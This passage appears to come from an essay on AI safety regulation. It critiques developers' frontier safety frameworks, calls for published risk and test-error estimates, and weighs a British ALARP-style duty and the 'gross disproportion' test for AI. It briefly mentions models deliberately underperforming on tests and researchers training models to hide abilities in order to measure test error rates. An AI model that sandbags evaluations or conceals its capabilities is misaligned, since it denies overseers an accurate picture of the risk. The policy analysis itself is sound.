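Their argument begins with the limits of testing. A test can show that a model is able to perform a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is unable to, because users may later find a better method or the model may have underperformed deliberately. Developers also test only for dangers they have thought of. Going ahead makes sense only if the chance of having missed something serious is low, and none of the five frameworks included a way to estimate that chance.

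Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's framework as an example. The company said that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. It also promised a compelling case that no danger it had left out posed a substantial risk. They point out that the company could not make that case for persuasive AI while admitting this gap in its understanding.

They want developers to publish the total risk they expect to cause, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the amount of risk they will accept, with the reasoning behind each figure. If a developer can only guess at a figure, it would publish the guess and revise it later. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

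However, invented numbers can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and there is no accident record from which to estimate the risk of loss of control. An estimate of dangers that nobody has imagined is especially hard to defend. But it is reasonable now to demand a test's error rate, because researchers can train a model to hide an ability and count how often the testers find it.

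Anthropic has since replaced the policy they reviewed, but the new one still states no acceptable probability of catastrophe. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, but their point about missing estimates doesn't depend on that view.

A British-style duty would meet part of their demand without any numerical limit. If section 40 applied, a developer that had never measured how often its tests miss a dangerous ability would struggle to prove that better testing was not reasonably practicable. The duty would push the company to look for what it had missed, but would not define how much remaining risk was too much.

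### What AI regulation lacks

ALARP also depends on a competent regulator, which Britain lacks for frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests these models, but it is a research body. Governments often create such regulators only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan cite the dam safety law that Congress passed in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

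Another gap is access, because an AI inspector would need to examine models that the company uses only internally, along with its training records and failed tests. Ziosi and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to give outside assessors enough access without risking leaks or misuse, and how to keep assessors independent of the companies they assess. The Nimrod's safety case missed the fuel leak even though it had an independent adviser.

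Even full access to the company would not provide enough information to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. An AI developer cannot estimate the frequency of terrorist attacks from its own records, as a chemical company largely can for leaks. A regulator would have to share some secret information with developers or estimate the frequency of attacks itself.

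The burden of proof is easier to fix because Parliament could copy section 40 into an AI law. The EU and American laws leave it to the authorities to prove a breach.

Harm across borders is the hardest gap to close. Koessler and colleagues think an AI limit may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally. Britain could stop a release in London but not one in California. Nuclear power offers only a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards, many of which are not binding, and national regulators issue the licences. This arrangement is tolerable for reactors because most of the damage from an accident usually falls near the plant, so each government has a strong reason to be strict.

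Britain could establish the competence, the access and the burden of proof through legislation and spending, but it would need other countries for the international part. A domestic duty would still be worth having for models that companies develop in Britain, but it would not cap the risk to people in Britain.

### An AI duty without "gross" disproportion

If Parliament modelled an AI duty on the 1974 Act, it would have to decide whether to keep the gross disproportion test. In the example of the £5 billion model, a factor of 10 requires the company to withhold the model once the chance of an attack passes 2.5 per cent. Plain proportionality, with a factor of 1, would raise that threshold to 25 per cent. A nuclear operator held only to plain proportionality would still need a licence and have to answer to ONR about the Basic Safety Levels, but an AI developer in Britain would face no such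 check.

The case for relaxing the test is also weaker for AI. Fingleton's best examples concern tiny radiation doses that engineers can calculate, from reactors that resemble earlier ones. Prospect, a trade union with members in the nuclear industry, wants the debate to distinguish the first plant of its kind from one of many. A frontier model with new abilities is closer to the first plant, so the margin for error that the gross disproportion test provides matters more. Fingleton's proposed factor about restricting a desirable activity would weaken the duty further, because a developer could say that any delay restricts a desirable activity.

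An AI law need not inherit any of this. Parliament could write "grossly disproportionate" into an AI law whatever it decides about reactors.

The plan for ministers to define tolerable risk in the nuclear sector would be more useful to copy. If ministers did the same for AI, a developer could not use a model's profits to justify exceeding the upper limit, and the choice between gross and plain disproportion would matter only for risks below that limit.
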